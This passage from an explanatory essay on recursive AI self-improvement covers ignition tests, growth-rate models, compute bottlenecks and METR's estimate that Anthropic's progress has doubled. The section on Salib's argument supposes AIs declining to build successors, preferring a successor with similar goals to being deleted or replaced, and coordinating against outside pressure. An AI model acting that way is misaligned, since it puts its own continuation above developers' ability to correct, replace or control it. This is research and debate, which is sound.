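For the improvements to compound, the improved agent must also be better at making the next one. The main run didn't test this, because Weco's production agent, not the improved agent, proposed all 99 rewrites.

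Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they called an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had both Weco's production agent and the improved agent itself try to improve it further. Each made three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent reached its final level in about 20 steps rather than 40, but Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have cost too much.

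Few researchers directly compare earlier and later versions of an improver. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed that the improvement process itself had got better, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Three of the four found the later one better, and one had mixed results.

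The common starting point matters because some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose two agents both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver works on the second, the later one will look eight times as good even if the improvers are identical. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results have a related limitation. The system reached 50.0 percent when its improver could change too, and 39.0 percent when the improver stayed fixed. Letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but the two runs worked on different agents along the way, so the difference doesn't measure how much better the later improver was.

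*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports one of the four stricter comparisons. The original improver added 4.9 points to a system, and an updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. This is direct evidence of an AI system getting better at improving AI systems, but it comes from one system under one budget. Over longer runs, the gains still levelled off, though later and at a higher level.

Agents that edit their own code tend to stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can detect, as the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains. A research team at Cambridge is developing a method to avoid this, but a system's progress is harder to measure when it changes its own tests.

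*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a September 2026 survey of the field, found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It found no study that established reliably accelerating improvement. In terms of Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison, researchers have shown that one improvement can help produce another, but not that the chain keeps growing.

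### Would an AI want to?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks an AI might be able to improve itself but choose not to. People worry about building an AI more capable than they are because it might have different goals and they might be unable to stop it. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI deciding whether to build a more capable successor would have the same reasons to worry. He says words like "fear" can be read as metaphors, since the argument only requires the AI to act as if it had such worries.

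He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help if each AI gets credit only for its own paper clips, because they will then compete for resources.

A seed AI was supposed to avoid this problem by keeping its goals intact as it rewrote its code. That would be harder for a trained network. Training may have given it goals that differ from the ones its developers specified, and those goals are encoded in weights that neither it nor anyone else can read. If it trained a successor on the same objective, the successor could still end up with different goals.

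Salib thinks AIs will probably learn to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later be able to guarantee a successor's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also argues that AIs could coordinate to resist competitive pressure better than people can.

Readers of an earlier version raised several objections. Many improvements, such as faster chips or better tools, seem unlikely to change an AI's goals. Salib agreed that some of these improvements carry less risk, but expected them to produce smaller gains. Another reader thought an AI with simple goals could pass them on more easily, so the AIs most willing to improve themselves might be the dangerous ones. An AI that expected its developers to delete or replace it might also prefer a successor with roughly similar goals to having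 no successor.

A more practical objection is that the AI may not be the one deciding. A company can ask an agent to improve a piece of machine-learning code, and the agent can do so without considering whether the result will share its goals. In AIDE², the outer agent rewrote another agent because Weco had set it that task. This shows that an AI's own preferences need not play much part in the process. It doesn't really test Salib's prediction, though, because the rewrites did not threaten anything the outer agent might have wanted to preserve.

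bhauth had already rejected the assumption that agents protect their goals. People go to university or have children while knowing that it will probably change what they care about. Some people are also enthusiastic about building superhuman AI without knowing how to control it, which they would not be if intelligent agents always refused to create successors with different goals. In a follow-up post, *Self-improvement executors are not goal-maximizers* (2023), bhauth explained that agents carry out the behaviours that evolution or training has given them, and that describing them as pursuing a goal is a simplification. An AI trained to improve AI systems may therefore keep doing so even when this works against its other goals. bhauth also expected an AI's goals to change more the more it improved itself, so the danger Salib describes could be real without being enough to stop it.

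## How fast would progress go if AI did the research?

If AIs take over the work of building their successors, the speed of progress depends on how much research they do and how hard the next improvement is to find. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further improvement takes.

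A more capable AI adds to the optimisation power. But building it used up the easier improvements, so recalcitrance has probably risen too. Progress speeds up only if optimisation power rises faster than recalcitrance, and the ratio alone doesn't show whether it will.

### Putting numbers into the ratio

Economists make the ratio exact with a standard formula for research. Let S be the software level, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

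growth rate of S = c × L^λ ÷ S^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to more labour. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate. The exponent β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time S doubles, unless labour increases.

Once AIs do all the research, L is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

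Suppose λ is 1.2, β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months. Each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. The second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. Because each time shrinks by the same factor, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months.

Other values of r give very different results, again with β at 1 and a first doubling of six months:

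| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.32 times | 23 years | Endless |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 10 years | Endless |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years | Endless |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.0 | 0.5 times | 1 year | 1 year |

On these assumptions, self-improvement would move at a pace people could follow across a fairly wide range of returns. A thousandfold improvement takes between one and ten years for any r from 0.8 to 2, and a loop only slightly above the threshold takes years to make much progress. Yudkowsky had argued that this range was extremely narrow, and that self-improvement would otherwise either stall or explode.

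His claim holds up better for the end of the process. With r at 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes six weeks, and all the doublings after the tenth take less than a year in total. Real software can't keep doubling forever, so the formula must fail at some point, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

The speed also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not only on r. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. A λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.75 also give an r of 1.2, but the series then takes 61 months instead of 46. The starting pace matters even more, because all the times in the table scale with it. If the first doubling took two weeks, the 46 months would shrink to about three and a half.

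### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that progress would start fast and that r is above 1. Soon after AI could do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. To estimate r, Forethought compared the growth of AI software with growth in the number of human researchers, a rough measure of research effort, and found that software had probably grown faster. It concluded that the first AIs able to do all the research might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on the same computers.

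The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as labour, and experiments take a great deal of computing power. By one estimate, they used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used only 10 percent. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill raised the objection in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI, and called for experiments to settle the question.

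Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour raises output by only 41 percent. In the worked example, λ falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and r falls with it. A thousandfold improvement then takes 23 years rather than three, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Equal weights are only an assumption, and labour may replace more of the compute than they imply. Researchers who think harder can choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using figures for staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly a company shifts from labour to compute when compute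 becomes relatively cheaper. If it is above 1, one can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing without more compute.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest models each company could afford. Those models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was about zero.

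A software explosion requires only an r above 1 if the elasticity is 2.58, but if the elasticity is near zero, it requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Their 27 data points can't settle which estimate is right. They also had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed.

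Training runs are another limit, as DragonGod's argument about cost suggested. In the worked example, each doubling from the sixth onwards takes three months or less, so a three-month training run would slow the loop down. Forethought replied that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so training runs could get shorter as the software improved.

This reply assumes that better algorithms still help when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for large models and 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme case, a new algorithm would bring no benefit until a company had enough compute to use it. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing, and they might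 look for different ones if compute were fixed.

### Could the loop sustain itself yet?

Forethought assumed AIs that can do all of AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asked whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do some of the research. He separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

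Progress can be limited by either the share of research tasks AIs can do or how efficiently they do them. If AIs can do 90 percent of the tasks, the remaining 10 percent limits the whole project no matter how many copies are running. If AIs learn to do more tasks but become no more efficient, the same compute is spread over more work. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1.

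Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability, mainly from METR's measurements of how long a task AIs can complete. For efficiency he estimated 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Under the table's other assumptions, a thousandfold improvement would take 48 years at the low end of that interval and nine months at the high end. A software explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli left out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49 percent is probably too high if either is a serious limit.

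Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, tested the loop against data from AI companies. METR published a summary of their model in July 2026. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

1. The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they use 1.
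2. The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
3. The effect of capability on research is how much each extra point on that index adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this directly.

The last number must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each point has to add more than about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. If that gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent. To reach 15 percent per point, AI would have had to make the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

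Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the shortfall larger. But they also expect each point to be worth more as AI improves, so the loop could still cross the threshold soon. Estimates of algorithmic progress for the largest models also vary, from 2.5 to 10 times a year, partly because they cover different stages of training. With research effort tripling each year, they imply a return to research between 0.8 and 2.1.

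### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in 2026, METR staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing employees. Anthropic did not pay them, although AI companies do give METR access to their systems and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

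Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

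METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the first part of Anthropic's speed-up, in late 2025. Progress can accelerate for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

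Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling has some public support, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends largely on METR's judgement.

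Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress at the old pace before and after. He thought the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out. According to him, METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

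### From a doubling to superintelligence?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the doubling implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in four steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on software. If software caused the overall pace to double, software progress itself must have sped up by more, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, she used 2 to 3.
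2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. She gave them equal weight, so labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months, keeping up the doubled pace might take a speed-up in labour of about 10 times.
4. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate.

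She means that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in each other's way. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The labour estimate is sensitive to the weights. If labour had a weight of one third instead of half, step 2 would give 8 to 27 times. If labour and experiments could not replace each other at all, no amount of AI labour would have doubled the pace. So if METR is right about what caused the doubling, it is evidence against the strongest version of the compute objection.

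Most earlier estimates were lower than Cotra's. In a spring survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. With equal weights, that would speed up software research by only 20 to 40 percent. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day implied at least a doubling of each researcher's output, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. Before METR's assessment, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up in labour very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected overall progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That forecast was too low if METR's central estimate is correct.

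The extrapolation is weaker than the estimate of the current speed-up. Anthropic's pace could double once, because its researchers now have much better tools, and then stay the same or fall back. As Cotra's third step shows, the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and has to grow faster still for the acceleration to compound. One year of data isn't enough to establish that the speed-up in labour will keep growing in this way.

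On average, her figures also fall short of Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, which is a 15 percent rise in research effort per index point. With equal weights, ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the research effort, or about 7 percent a point over the 16 points in their calculation. Anthropic's newer models have probably gained more points since, which would lower that figure. However, the average could hide a recent rise, because staff reported a speed-up of about four times in the spring and about twelve times by the autumn.

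METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks with answers that a computer or person can easily check. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in such tasks, including programming and mathematics, than across all abilities. AI's ability to improve algorithms could then grow faster and faster while its progress in less well-specified work stayed slow, unless one of the new algorithms also helped it learn that kind of work.
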